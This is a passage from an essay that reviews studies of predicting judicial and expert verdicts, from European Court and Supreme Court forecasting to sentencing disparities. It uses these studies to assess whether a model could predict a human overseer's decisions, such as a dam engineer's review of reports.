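For 2019, the best model closed about 81% of the gap between the base rate and a perfect score when it had the judgment's facts, but only 22% when it had the earlier documents. Length doesn't explain the difference, because trimming the judgments' facts to match the shorter documents did not consistently lower the scores of the simplest model, which counts phrases. More powerful models didn't help much with the earlier documents. A neural network scored 65% on them, slightly below the phrase counter's 67%, although it scored 92% on the 2019 judgments, compared with the phrase counter's 79%. The neural network's extra ability seems to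 have helped mainly with reading the Court's own write-up of the facts.

Leakage doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment's facts follow an investigation and include the government's reply, so they also reflect what the Court had since learned. A forecaster has neither this later information nor anything leaked from the verdict.

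The 2020 results are an unexplained exception. Accuracy fell below the base rate with both kinds of document, and the researchers found nothing unusual about that year's cases. They had trained the models on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the models couldn't learn that violations were more common. That makes the base rate harder to beat, but it doesn't explain why the scores on judgments dropped so suddenly.

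Forecasting from an application as it first arrives could be harder still, because the Court sends these summaries to governments for only about 15–20% of applications, and the questions it attaches often hint at how it views the complaint. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a public website that forecasts rulings from the same kind of document and shows the forecasts beside the actual rulings. Its accuracy is around 70%.

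Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues describe a study in which predictions improved as people worked on a case. The task was to predict whether the bar association would investigate a complaint of misconduct against an American lawyer. Predictions from the text of the complaint scored at most 0.52 out of 1 on a measure similar to the F1 score. Adding the codes that intake staff had assigned after reading the complaint raised this to 0.70, so part of the apparent improvement in prediction came from a human's preliminary verdict.

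Leakage can also come from a court's house style. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) discusses models that predicted rulings of France's Court of Cassation with up to 98.6% accuracy. That court typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors, selon le moyen, que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the lower court. A model can use this difference to predict the ruling without understanding the dispute. The same could happen if developers trained a predictor on the dam engineer's own summaries of reports.

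### What the judge's identity adds

If two judges would decide the same case differently, a predictor should do better when it has the judge's name. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that Colombian asylum applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

If these two judges heard equal numbers of applicants, someone who always predicted refusal from the first and success from the second would be right 91.5% of the time. Without the judges' names, the best constant guess would be refusal, which would be right 53.5% of the time. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), Dunn, Sagun and colleagues correctly predicted 80% of outcomes in real cases at the moment a case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. The prediction used nothing about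 what had happened to the applicant, so its accuracy is a reason to doubt the verdicts.

Differences in grant rates can also come from the cases each judge receives. Zambrano recounts a study of asylum decisions by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, who selected three judges with very high grant rates and three with very low ones. The low-granting judges had received a disproportionate share of vulnerable applicants, such as unaccompanied or young claimants and LGBT people. Such cases succeeded much more often when the high-granting judges heard them. A model's F1 score rose from 89.8 on all the decisions to 93.8 on those of the six judges. Some of that rise was inevitable, since the researchers had chosen the six for their extreme grant rates.

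A judge's name can be a proxy for other things too. In a 2020 experiment that Zambrano also describes, a model predicted 65% of Strasbourg outcomes from the judges' surnames alone. But the Court allocates cases partly by country, and some countries violate particular rights far more often than others, so the surnames may have indicated which government was involved.

Zambrano's own study compares models of individual judges with a model of judges in general, using 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors that judges may consider but does not rank them, which leaves judges plenty of room to apply their personal views. The courts placed the child with the mother in 67% of rulings, with the father in 22%, and with each parent part of the time in the rest. A language model extracted features from each judgment, including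 what each parent had asked for, the child's preference, any history of abuse, and each parent's housing and work. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a single model on the 11,975 rulings by all the other judges.

The paper's abstract contrasts a best score of 92.85 for a judge-specific model with 82.63 for the pooled one, using the F1 score averaged across the three outcomes. These scores come from different test cases. The first comes from just 63 rulings by one judge, and the second from 2,376 rulings by many. Zambrano's fuller results allow a fairer comparison, in which both models predict the same judge's rulings:

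| Type of model | Judges for whom the judge-specific model did better | Average advantage (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 9 of 13 | 2.9 |
| Support vector classifier | 9 of 13 | 5.8 |

The judge-specific models scored about three to six points higher on average than the pooled models, even though each had far fewer examples to learn from. With the third type of model, the judge behind the 92.85 score was one of the exceptions. In the run used for this comparison, the pooled model scored 88.6 on that judge's rulings and the judge-specific model scored 86.5.

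Even this advantage may not come entirely from the judges' personal habits. Cases in the data involve almost two children on average. If rulings on siblings ended up in both the training and the test data, the judge-specific models were trained on the answers to some test cases, while the pooled model was not. The test sets are also small, and some results fit poorly with the idea that every judge has a distinctive way of ruling. A random forest trained on the rulings of a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, scored 92.1 on the rulings of a judge on the island of Réunion, while the forest trained on the Réunion judge's own rulings scored 84.7.

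Both kinds of model probably also benefit from leakage. Zambrano chose features that people could know before the ruling, but the language model extracted them from the finished judgment. Some of these features, such as whether a parent is fit or is "invested" in the child, are close to the judge's conclusions. Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes against 500 hand-labelled rulings but did not check the extracted features in the same way.

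### A profile without a name

A judge's name helps a predictor only if the predictor has data about that judge. A description of how the judge thinks might carry the same information in a more general form. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models could use such descriptions to predict the positions of US Supreme Court justices.

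Each justice's profile covered fourteen questions of legal philosophy, such as whether judges should follow the text of a law or its purpose, and whether the meaning of the constitution is fixed or changes with society. A language model made the profile by reading the justice's earlier opinions, marking which side each opinion leaned towards, and averaging the marks. Ten models then received the facts of a case, a yes-or-no legal question and a profile without the justice's name, and had to predict the justice's answer.

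The test used 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent that gave opposite answers to the question. The models had to predict each author's answer. Without a profile, the input is the same for both authors, so a model that gives the same answer both times gets exactly one right. Accuracy without the profile is therefore 50%, and anything above that must come from the profile.

Profiles raised average accuracy to 61.7%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 71.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did worst, at 51.5%. Profiles that averaged many opinions raised accuracy by 11.7 points, while those built from only the latest sign of each tendency raised it by 8.8. Politics did not account for all of the gain, since the remaining thirteen questions still raised accuracy by about 10 points when Zheng and colleagues removed the one closest to ordinary political ideology. But views on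 legal method often go along with political views, so the profile may still have conveyed the justice's politics indirectly.

The results without profiles show a serious leakage problem. The models' answers matched the Court's actual ruling in 90.9% of cases, whereas always giving the more common answer would have matched 57.3%. Katz's model predicted about 70% of past rulings correctly, so the language models are very unlikely to have worked out their answers from a summary of the facts. All the cases dated from 2005 to 2025, and the models had probably learned the rulings in training.

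This memory made dissenters hard to predict. With profiles, the models were right about 82.9% of majority authors but only 40.6% of dissenters, worse than tossing a coin. A profile could change a prediction only if it outweighed the remembered answer. Some models may also have recognised the justice from the profile and remembered that justice's vote, a possibility that Zheng and colleagues do not rule out.

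The approach could still suit an overseer who gives reasons. The dam engineer's past reviews might show that he or she consistently rejects second-hand soil data, or is willing to accept a small flood risk for a secure water supply. A profile of these views could help predict verdicts on kinds of report the engineer has never reviewed, where a record of approvals and rejections would be little use.

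### France's ban on profiling judges

Zambrano had to hide the judges' identities because, since 23 March 2019, French law has banned reusing the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Zambrano's software replaced each name with a random French word before a separate process extracted the outcomes. But the paper lists each judge's city and years of service, so a local lawyer might still guess who some of them are.

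France introduced the ban as it was preparing to put its court decisions online. The Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws, upheld it in March 2019. According to the Council, parliament wanted to prevent people from using profiles to pressure judges or to pick the court most likely to favour them. Profiles can also be unfair. A judge who receives unusually weak asylum claims will have a low grant rate even if they are generous, and a published ranking would not show why.

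Critics object that the ban protects inconsistent judges from scrutiny. A French researcher could not publish a table of asylum grant rates by named judge, even if the differences were as large as those in Miami. The ban also doesn't affect what lawyers learn from experience. A lawyer who has appeared before a judge for twenty years knows that judge's habits well, while a newcomer or a person without a lawyer could learn them only from the data.

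People can pick a favourable judge only if they can choose who hears the case. An operator with profiles of two dam engineers could send a doubtful report to the more lenient one, unless the reviewer was drawn at random. With a random draw, the operator could openly compare the engineers and find out why one approves so many more reports.

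## Forecasting Supreme Court rulings in advance

Forecasting a case before the court rules avoids most of the leakage that affects studies of past rulings. It also allows a fair comparison with human experts, who already know the outcomes of famous past cases.

### The 2002 contest

In 2002 the political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn and the legal academics Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim set out to forecast every case argued before the US Supreme Court in its coming term. Epstein explains in *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions* that the team compared two theories. Political scientists tend to see rulings as a product of politics and the facts of a case, while many lawyers believe rulings follow from law and legal principle. A statistical model represented the first theory and a panel of legal specialists the second.

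The model, a set of decision trees, received six facts about each case: the lower court it came from, the area of law, the type of party appealing, the type of opposing party, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the appeal included a constitutional claim. It had no information about the legal arguments. The panel consisted of 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. Each expert forecast only cases in their own field, before oral argument, the hearing where the justices question both sides' lawyers (Stiglitz 2026, *The Predictable Court*).

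The model predicted 75% of case outcomes correctly, while the experts' individual predictions were right 59% of the time. Letting the experts vote on each case raised their score to 66%, closing more than two-fifths of the gap, because their individual errors could cancel out.

The model predicted 67% of individual justices' votes correctly, and the experts predicted 68%. They could do about equally well on votes but differ on outcomes because some votes matter more than others. For example, if the Court reverses a decision 5–4, a forecaster who predicted 8–1 for reversal, wrongly adding three dissenters to the majority, has six of the nine votes right. A forecaster who predicted 7–2 against reversal, getting all four dissenters right but missing three of the majority, also has six right but has the wrong outcome. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking* (Martin,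 Quinn and Ruger, 2004) attributes much of the model's success to its better predictions for the five most conservative justices, including Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided close cases.

The same nine justices had sat together for years, which gave the model a long and consistent record to learn from, so the contest does not show that six facts are enough to predict any court. When Stiglitz retrained a slightly simplified version of the model on recent terms and ran it on the 2024 term, it got 72% of cases right, one percentage point less than always guessing "reverse".

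### A language model and a crowd

Stiglitz's own forecaster, the Experience Model, is a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model from Meta, that he fine-tuned (trained further) on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. He then tested it on the 2024 term, which ran from October 2024 to the following summer. The full dataset contains about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes.

Other language models first condense the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the transcript of oral argument into a structured summary, which the model uses to make its forecast. The summary covers what is legally at stake, how often each justice questioned each side, how hostile the questions were and who interrupted whom. Stiglitz left out news commentary and the date of the ruling, so the forecast uses only what was available when the argument ended.

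For each justice, the model estimates the probability of a vote to reverse. A simulation then draws nine votes 10,000 times and counts how often a majority votes to reverse. The simulation has to account for justices' tendency to vote together. If nine justices each have a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the chance of a reversal is 73% when they decide independently and 60% when they always vote as a block. Stiglitz estimated the strength of this tendency from earlier cases.

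The human predictions came from FantasySCOTUS, an online game in which people predict the justices' votes. The law professor Josh Blackman, who also worked on the Katz model, launched it in 2009. Thousands of people have played since, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Oyez! Oyez! Oyez! The October Term 2025 of FantasySCOTUS* (2025). Stiglitz compared the crowd's results with those of the Experience Model and reran the older models on the same term.

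| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Experience Model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |
| Katz model | 68% | 75% |
| Katz model, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Six-fact model from the 2002 contest | 68% | 72% |
| Always guessing "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The crowd had more information and time than the Experience Model, whose forecast was final once the argument ended. Players could read commentary, follow the political news, notice that a ruling was taking unusually long, and change their predictions until just before the decision. These advantages may explain why the crowd did better on votes, and they make the model's lead on cases more impressive.

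Blackman writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* that the best FantasySCOTUS players have correctly predicted up to 85% of cases. That figure is a weaker measure of human ability than the crowd's average, because a large game will produce some high scores by luck. A player who is right 75% of the time in the long run has about a 4% chance of getting at least 85% of 56 cases right, so about 40 of a thousand such players would do so.

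### How much the 82% proves

The 2024 test covered only 56 cases, so the standard error on 82% is about 5 percentage points. A 95% range runs from roughly 72% to 92%, which includes both the crowd's score and the base rate.

The model predicted 46 cases correctly, five more than the 41 it would have got by always guessing "reverse". Stiglitz's results imply that it predicted "reverse" 47 times and "affirm", meaning that the lower court's decision stands, nine times. Seven of the nine "affirm" predictions were right, so departing from the simple rule gained the model seven cases and lost it two. If each departure had been equally likely to be right or wrong, the model would still have got at least seven of the nine right about 9% of the time. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that the model beats always guessing "reverse".

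The evidence that the model can tell cases apart is much stronger. The Court affirmed in only 15 of the 56 cases, and nine cases picked at random would include seven or more of those affirmances less than once in a thousand tries. The model clearly has some skill, but when most cases end the same way, even skill adds only a few correct predictions.

The comparison with the crowd is even closer. Stiglitz's breakdown by vote margin covers 54 cases, and its percentages work out to 44 correct outcomes for the model and 42 for the crowd. The claim that the model outperformed people at predicting case outcomes rests on a difference this small in one term.

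Leakage is less of a worry here than in most studies of past rulings. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the term began, so the base model could not have learned the outcomes. But if the models that condensed the documents were trained on news of a ruling, their account of what was at stake could hint at who won. Stiglitz has been posting forecasts for the 2025 term online before the rulings, which is a cleaner test of the model.

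### When the model is confident

The Experience Model's Brier score for votes was 0.17, an improvement of about a quarter over the score of about 0.23 from giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal. Stiglitz compares the model with a forecaster who is always certain of reversal, which scores 0.35 and is an easy baseline to beat. For cases, the model scored 0.16, against about 0.20 for always stating the 73% base rate.

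Stiglitz also reports a calibration error of 0.058 for votes, which means the model's probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average. He sorted the predictions into ten groups by stated probability, measured the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of reversals in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For cases, he used only three groups because there were so few cases, and the error was 0.09.

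The model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident, which is the property an overseer would want most. But there were probably few such cases. Stiglitz found that the predicted chances of reversal fit a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which would put about 14 of the 56 cases above 0.75. Even with no errors in 14 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

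Almost no cases on the same curve fall below 0.25, so the model hardly ever predicted with confidence that the Court would affirm. A predictor like this for the dam engineer could identify some reports that the engineer would almost certainly approve, but it would rarely predict a rejection with confidence.

Stiglitz takes the shortage of extreme probabilities as support for the theory that lopsided disputes settle and close ones go to court. The theory may be right, but the probabilities would look similar if the model lacked information. A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual cases would assign the base rate to all of them, even if a well-informed lawyer could identify half as certain losers.

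### Where prediction fails

Most of the Experience Model's errors were predictions of reversal in cases that the Court affirmed. It wrongly predicted eight of the 15 affirmances, including five of the six unanimous ones. One of those five upheld the law threatening to ban TikTok. Stiglitz suggests that the model defaults to the more common outcome when it finds no strong signal in a case. A model that did the same in AI oversight would let bad outputs through.

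Agreement among the justices did not make a case much easier to forecast. The model got 87% of unanimous cases right, 89% of 6–3 cases, 75% of 5–4 cases and 60% of 7–2 cases. The crowd's scores followed nearly the same pattern. Many 6–3 rulings follow the familiar split between the six conservatives and the three liberals. A unanimous ruling may depend on a technical point that barely came up in the lower court, such as whether the Court has the power to hear the case.

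This also helps explain why the model predicted about 90% of June cases correctly, compared with 67% of those from March to May. The Court usually releases its most controversial rulings in June, and lawyers often assume that these are its hardest, but a case can be important and bitterly contested even when everyone knows how each justice will vote.

Criminal procedure seemed to be the hardest area for the model, which predicted six of ten cases correctly. Leaving those cases out would raise its overall accuracy from 82% to 87%. Stiglitz considers three explanations: the law in this area may leave more to the justices' discretion, the model may know it less well, or defendants facing prison may pursue appeals that a company would abandon. Ten cases are too few to show which explanation is right, or even whether the difference is real. The model correctly predicted 69% of individual votes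 in criminal procedure cases and 71% in economic cases.

Accuracy also varied by justice, but these figures are misleading without each justice's base rate. The table below gives the base rates, calculated from Stiglitz's results. Its last column shows how much accuracy changed when the model had access to oral argument.

| Justice | Model's accuracy | Always guessing "reverse" | Gain from oral argument |
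|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | 68% | 10 points or more |
| Jackson | 86% | 71% | 10 points or more |
| Roberts | 77% | 73% | modest |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% | little or none |
| Kagan | 71% | 66% | modest |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 55% | 10 points or more |
| Thomas | 70% | 59% | little or none |
| Barrett | 70% | 66% | little or none |
| Alito | 67% | 56% | little or none |

Stiglitz describes Roberts as relatively predictable and Alito and Thomas as relatively unpredictable, but the model improved on the base rate by 11 points for both Alito and Thomas and by only four for Roberts. It did not improve on the base rate for Kavanaugh, who voted to reverse more often than any other justice. With about 56 votes per justice, many of these differences could be due to chance.

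Some errors suggest that the model had learned a justice's usual sympathies better than their reasoning. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man had been convicted under a law against false statements to a banking regulator. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas, who are generally sceptical of criminal defendants, would uphold the conviction. Both voted for the defendant, possibly because the law prohibits "false" statements and doesn't mention merely misleading ones. An engineer who usually approves reports from a trusted firm might likewise reject one for breaking a rule that rarely matters.

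Past votes are an even worse guide when the standards are changing. Stiglitz argues that a model trained on earlier rulings would probably have predicted that the families would lose *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal school segregation. Even their lawyer, Thurgood Marshall, doubted that the Court was ready to overturn its precedent.

### What oral argument adds

To measure the value of oral argument, Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without it. Accuracy on votes fell from 74% to 70%, and accuracy on cases from 82% to 71%. The second version predicted only seven affirmances and got three of them right.

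Without oral argument, the model predicted case outcomes slightly less accurately than always guessing "reverse". It still beat the base rate on votes by about five points, so the briefs and the lower court's decision contained useful information. But the small advantage it had on outcomes with oral argument included depended entirely on the justices' questions.

The questions at oral argument come from the justices who will decide the case, after they have read the briefs and begun to form a view. Stiglitz describes a study of 28 cases in which Chief Justice Roberts found that the side facing more questions lost 86% of the time. A forecast that uses oral argument therefore relies partly on the justices' own preliminary reactions.

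As the table shows, the justices' questions improved the model's predictions for some justices more than others, and hardly helped for four of them. Without oral argument, the model got about 55% of Gorsuch's votes right, the same as always guessing "reverse". Stiglitz suggests that Gorsuch's legal views are too complex to infer from the basic features of a case, so Gorsuch's questions give the model information it cannot get elsewhere. The model already predicted Sotomayor and Jackson about as well as most of their colleagues without oral argument, but they may reveal more of their thinking when they ask questions.

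The justices' questions alone are also a poor guide to how they will rule. CourtCast, a model built by the data scientist Chris Nasrallah, used only the transcripts of oral arguments, including how many words the justices addressed to each lawyer. ABA Journal's *Computer model uses SCOTUS arguments to predict outcomes* reports that it was 70% accurate, only slightly better than always picking the side that appealed, which had won 68% of cases under Chief Justice Roberts at the time.

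The justices' questions at oral argument don't always predict the ruling, either. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the police had obtained phone-location records for everyone near a crime scene, including Okello Chatrie. Feldman (2026) notes in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* that the Associated Press came away from the argument thinking the Court was inclined to allow such searches. The Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts police searches.

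Most oversight proposals give the predictor nothing like an oral argument. A model that reads the dam report and forecasts the engineer's verdict is closer to Stiglitz's second version, which scored 71%. If the engineer spent ten minutes with the report and wrote down some questions, the predictor might do considerably better. This would take far less of the engineer's time than a full day's review, though the questions might reveal little if the engineer had Kavanaugh's habits.

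### General-purpose language models

Fine-tuning a model takes expertise and a large collection of past cases, so a lawyer is more likely to paste the briefs into a commercial chatbot and ask who will win.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. All four models came out before the term opened in October 2025, so they could not have learned the rulings in training. They predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well. But Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case.

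In an invented example, a forecaster reads no briefs and relies only on the justices' ideological alignment, always predicting that the six conservatives will vote for the conservative side and the three liberals against it. Of ten cases, four split this way, three end in a unanimous conservative win and three in a unanimous liberal win. The forecaster gets all nine votes right in each of the first four cases, six in each of the next three and three in each of the last three. In total, the forecaster correctly predicts 63 of 90 votes, or 70%, and seven of the ten outcomes.

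All four models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow and often technical grounds. Stiglitz's model, although trained differently, also did poorly on technical rulings that united the justices. Both results suggest that language models more easily learn how each justice usually leans than when that leaning will not matter.

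The number of cases again limits what one term can establish. The Court heard 59 cases that term (Bomboy, 2026, in *The Supreme Court in Review*), so a model that got 80% of the outcomes right would have a standard error of about 5 points. Researchers would need many terms to distinguish two models whose true accuracies are 78% and 82%, and both models would be obsolete by then.

In *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026), Amit Haim and colleagues also prompted general models without retraining them. Stiglitz reports that these models got 76% to 82% of cases right in the 2023 term, slightly less than the human crowd that year. The best model matched the Experience Model's score, though on a different term. The 2023 term ended in mid-2024, so any model with more recent training data might have memorized some of the rulings. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which had probably memorized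 the rulings, matched 91% of outcomes, so memorization seems to have helped Haim's models less, if at all.

Since the summer of 2025, *The Economist* has forecast Supreme Court rulings with SCOTUSbot, a system that uses a "digital twin" of each justice built from their votes, speeches and writings. The magazine published SCOTUSbot's forecasts before the ruling in *Trump v. Barbara*, which concerned President Trump's order denying citizenship to children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants or temporary visitors. At the start of April, The Economist's *Our prediction for how SCOTUS will rule on birthright citizenship* (2026) forecast a 5–4 or 6–3 defeat for the administration, based on the written briefs. By late May, The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) forecast an 8–1 defeat. The administration lost 6–3.

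SCOTUSbot had the right winner both times, but its later forecast was further from the actual vote. xAI's chatbot Grok made a similar error. In a conversation published almost a year before the ruling, it predicted that Thomas and Alito would support birthright citizenship, but both dissented, as JURIST's *How Would a Newborn Declare Allegiance?* (2026) recounts. The winner was fairly easy to guess because most lower courts and legal scholars had rejected the administration's argument, but it was harder to predict which justices would accept it.

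SCOTUSbot also forecast that Trump would lose a case over the removal of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Robin, in *How to read the Supreme Court*, lists the Federal Reserve's independence among the issues on which the Court rebuffed Trump. The magazine describes two earlier versions of the bot as "reasonably accurate", which is too vague to compare with the other forecasters. Even an exact score on headline cases would probably overstate the bot's overall accuracy, if famous rulings are as easy to predict as Stiglitz's June results suggest.

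Three commercial legal tools did well on *Chatrie*, where the prediction drawn from the courtroom argument was wrong. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a test in which CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé received the same materials after the argument but before the ruling. All three forecast a reversal, which meant a win for Chatrie. But this is only one case, and someone who had read nothing would also guess "reverse".

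The models in these studies are old. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. These forecasters are usually specialised systems, and general models are about six months behind them. Current systems would probably predict court cases better than Stiglitz's model, which was built on a 2024 base model. How much better is uncertain, because some of the difficulty comes from the cases themselves. If the justices are still undecided when the argument ends, even a better model cannot find their decision in the transcript.

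Blackman believes that AI has already overtaken his algorithm and his players. He adds in The Volokh Conspiracy that the Court itself has become easier to predict, because newer appointments have left fewer votes in doubt. In 2017, he and his co-authors suspected the opposite about the Roberts Court. He says interest has moved from whether the Court will reverse to how it will rule. An overseer's verdict also comes with reasons, and none of the accuracy figures for court forecasts measure whether a model could predict those reasons.

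### Forecasts that judges can see

Justice Sonia Sotomayor told law students in April 2026 that AI's success at forecasting the Court's rulings "shows we're way too predictable", and worried that the justices might not be opening their minds to new ideas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'*. A justice who shares this concern might look harder at arguments they would normally reject, and so become more difficult to forecast.

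Roberts has the opposite concern. He said in March 2026, according to Stiglitz, that ruling against a confident algorithm might take "a great deal of courage". A judge who gives in to that pressure makes the forecast come true, just as an engineer does by deferring to a predictor. Developers can hide forecasts from an overseer more easily than a court can avoid forecasts published in a magazine.

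Forecasts can also change which cases a court receives. If both sides trust the same prediction, they are more likely to settle, which saves time and money. But Stiglitz points out that courts update the law by hearing cases that look likely to lose. If those cases settle, the law changes more slowly, and future models have fewer unusual rulings to learn from.

Courts have some control over how well outsiders can forecast their rulings. Federal appeals courts usually assign three judges to a case, and the court in Washington, D.C. names them about two months before the argument, partly in the hope that more parties will settle. Some other appeals courts wait until the morning of the argument. Stiglitz suggests that courts could adjust this timing deliberately. To be less predictable, a court could also issue unsigned opinions or withhold dissents, as the Court of Justice of the European Union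 does. Forecasters would then have no individual votes to learn from, but the public could no longer see how each judge voted.

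## How often experts agree with one another and with themselves

A forecast can fail even when the model has learned everything about a judge. If a judge would uphold the same ruling on seven days out of ten and reverse it on the other three, the best possible forecast is "uphold", and it will be wrong 30% of the time. Every predictor of human verdicts faces a limit like this, which researchers can estimate by collecting more than one verdict on the same case.

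### The accuracy ceiling

If each fresh deliberation on a case has probability p of ending in "yes", the best guess is the more likely verdict, which will be right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The average of this probability across all cases is the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach.

Nobody can observe p directly, but researchers can ask for two verdicts on each case and count how often they match. Both are "yes" with probability p² and both are "no" with probability (1 − p)², so they match with probability

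a = p² + (1 − p)²

The average of a across cases is the agreement rate, A. Writing m for max(p, 1 − p) and solving for it gives

m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If all the cases are equally uncertain, a equals A in each of them, and the ceiling is (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. If some cases are more uncertain than others, the ceiling is lower, because m rises more and more slowly as a increases. But the ceiling cannot fall below A. Since m is at least as large as 1 − m, the sum m² + (1 − m)² is at most m² + m(1 − m), which is simply m. Therefore

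A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If the dam engineer's two verdicts match on 80% of reports, the best possible predictor would predict the engineer's verdict correctly on between 80% and 89% of reports. This ceiling is 89% if the engineer has an 89% chance of reaching the more likely verdict on every report. It is 80% if the engineer's verdict never changes on 60% of reports and either verdict is equally likely on the other 40%. The two verdicts then match on all of the first group and half of the second, which makes 80%, and the best predictor is right equally often.

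The operator should prefer the mix with the lower ceiling. In that mix, a good predictor could settle 600 of every 1,000 reports with certainty and send the other 400 to the engineer, whereas in the evenly uncertain mix every forecast has an 11% chance of being wrong. The operator would need four verdicts on each report to tell the two mixes apart, because three verdicts would all match 70% of the time in both. Four verdicts would split two against two on 15% of reports in the mix of clear and coin-toss cases, but on only 6% in the evenly uncertain one.

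The Brier score has a simpler limit. The lowest expected score on a case is p(1 − p), which equals (1 − a)/2, so the lowest possible average is (1 − A)/2. With 80% agreement that is 0.10, whatever the mix of cases. Stiglitz's court model scored 0.16 on case outcomes, which would be the best possible score if rerunning a case gave the same outcome 68% of the time on average. Supreme Court cases can't be rerun, so nobody knows how much of the model's error was avoidable.

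These formulas assume that the verdicts are independent and interchangeable. An engineer who remembers their first verdict will tend to repeat it, which makes agreement look too high. Verdicts from different people may not be interchangeable either. If two engineers never change their minds but agree on only 80% of reports, a predictor that knows which engineer will decide could still be right every time. Knowing which judge will decide also helps in the asylum cases, because the judges' grant rates differ so much. Agreement between experts therefore limits only a predictor that doesn't know who will decide. If the predictor does know, the limit depends on how often that expert agrees with their own earlier verdicts. A predictor can beat even that limit if it sees part of the deliberation, such as a justice's questions at oral argument.

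Developers can also raise the highest accuracy a predictor could reach by collecting several verdicts on each report and predicting the majority. If the more likely verdict on every report has an 89% chance of being given, the best predictor would match the majority of three verdicts 96% of the time. On reports where either verdict is equally likely, it would still be right only half the time. Collecting three verdicts would take 15 hours per report, at Ought's estimate of five hours each.

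### Fifty judges and the same defendants

In the spring of 1974, 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants on paper for *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974). Each judge received up to 30 presentence reports, the background documents that judges use when sentencing. The first 20 were real reports with the identifying details changed.

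In one case, the sentences for a union official convicted of extortionate lending and tax offences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. In 12 cases, this disagreement remained even after excluding the five harshest and five most lenient sentences. Judges with more than five years on the bench disagreed about as much as recent appointees.

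A verdict can be fairly predictable even when judges disagree. In a heroin possession case, 34 of 39 judges chose prison, so guessing "prison" would be right for 87% of them, although two judges picked at random would agree only 77% of the time. A counterfeiting case was less predictable. Between 12 and 23 of the 48 judges chose prison, so guessing "no prison" would be right for 52% to 75% of them.

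A predictor could adjust for a consistently harsh or lenient judge with a single number, but when Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in 13 of the cases, only three were consistently near one end. One judge gave the most lenient sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. Partridge and Eldridge suggest that each judge may have had a rational approach too complex to label harsh or soft. The judges' rankings would also vary if they were inconsistent with themselves, but the study could not test this because each judge sentenced each defendant only once.

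*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the sentences that 208 federal judges from across the country gave in 16 short invented cases. Each case listed seven facts, such as the type of crime and the defendant's record. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison time, a measure of how widely the sentences were spread. Differences in how severe judges were overall accounted for another 21%. Most of the remaining 34% came from judges reacting differently to particular facts. For example, they disagreed about how much worse bank robbery was than fraud.

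In this data, a predictor given only the case could explain at most 45% of the variance in sentences. Adding each judge's average severity would raise this to 66%, and adding how each judge reacted to individual facts would raise it to about 89%. Some of that last gain may be inconsistency that happened to look like a pattern, since these judges also saw each case only once. But many of the patterns are probably real, because when the interviewers later asked the judges how much each fact should matter, their answers closely matched their sentences.

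Judges' views on punishment also predicted their average sentences better than their career histories did. So a questionnaire about what the dam engineer considers important might help a predictor more than the engineer's CV would.

Both studies may overstate how much judges disagree in real courtrooms, because the judges' sentences were not carried out. A few of the 1974 sentences were unlawful, which suggests that some judges took less care than usual. In the 1981 study, the judges also had far less information than they would in court.

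### The same expert twice

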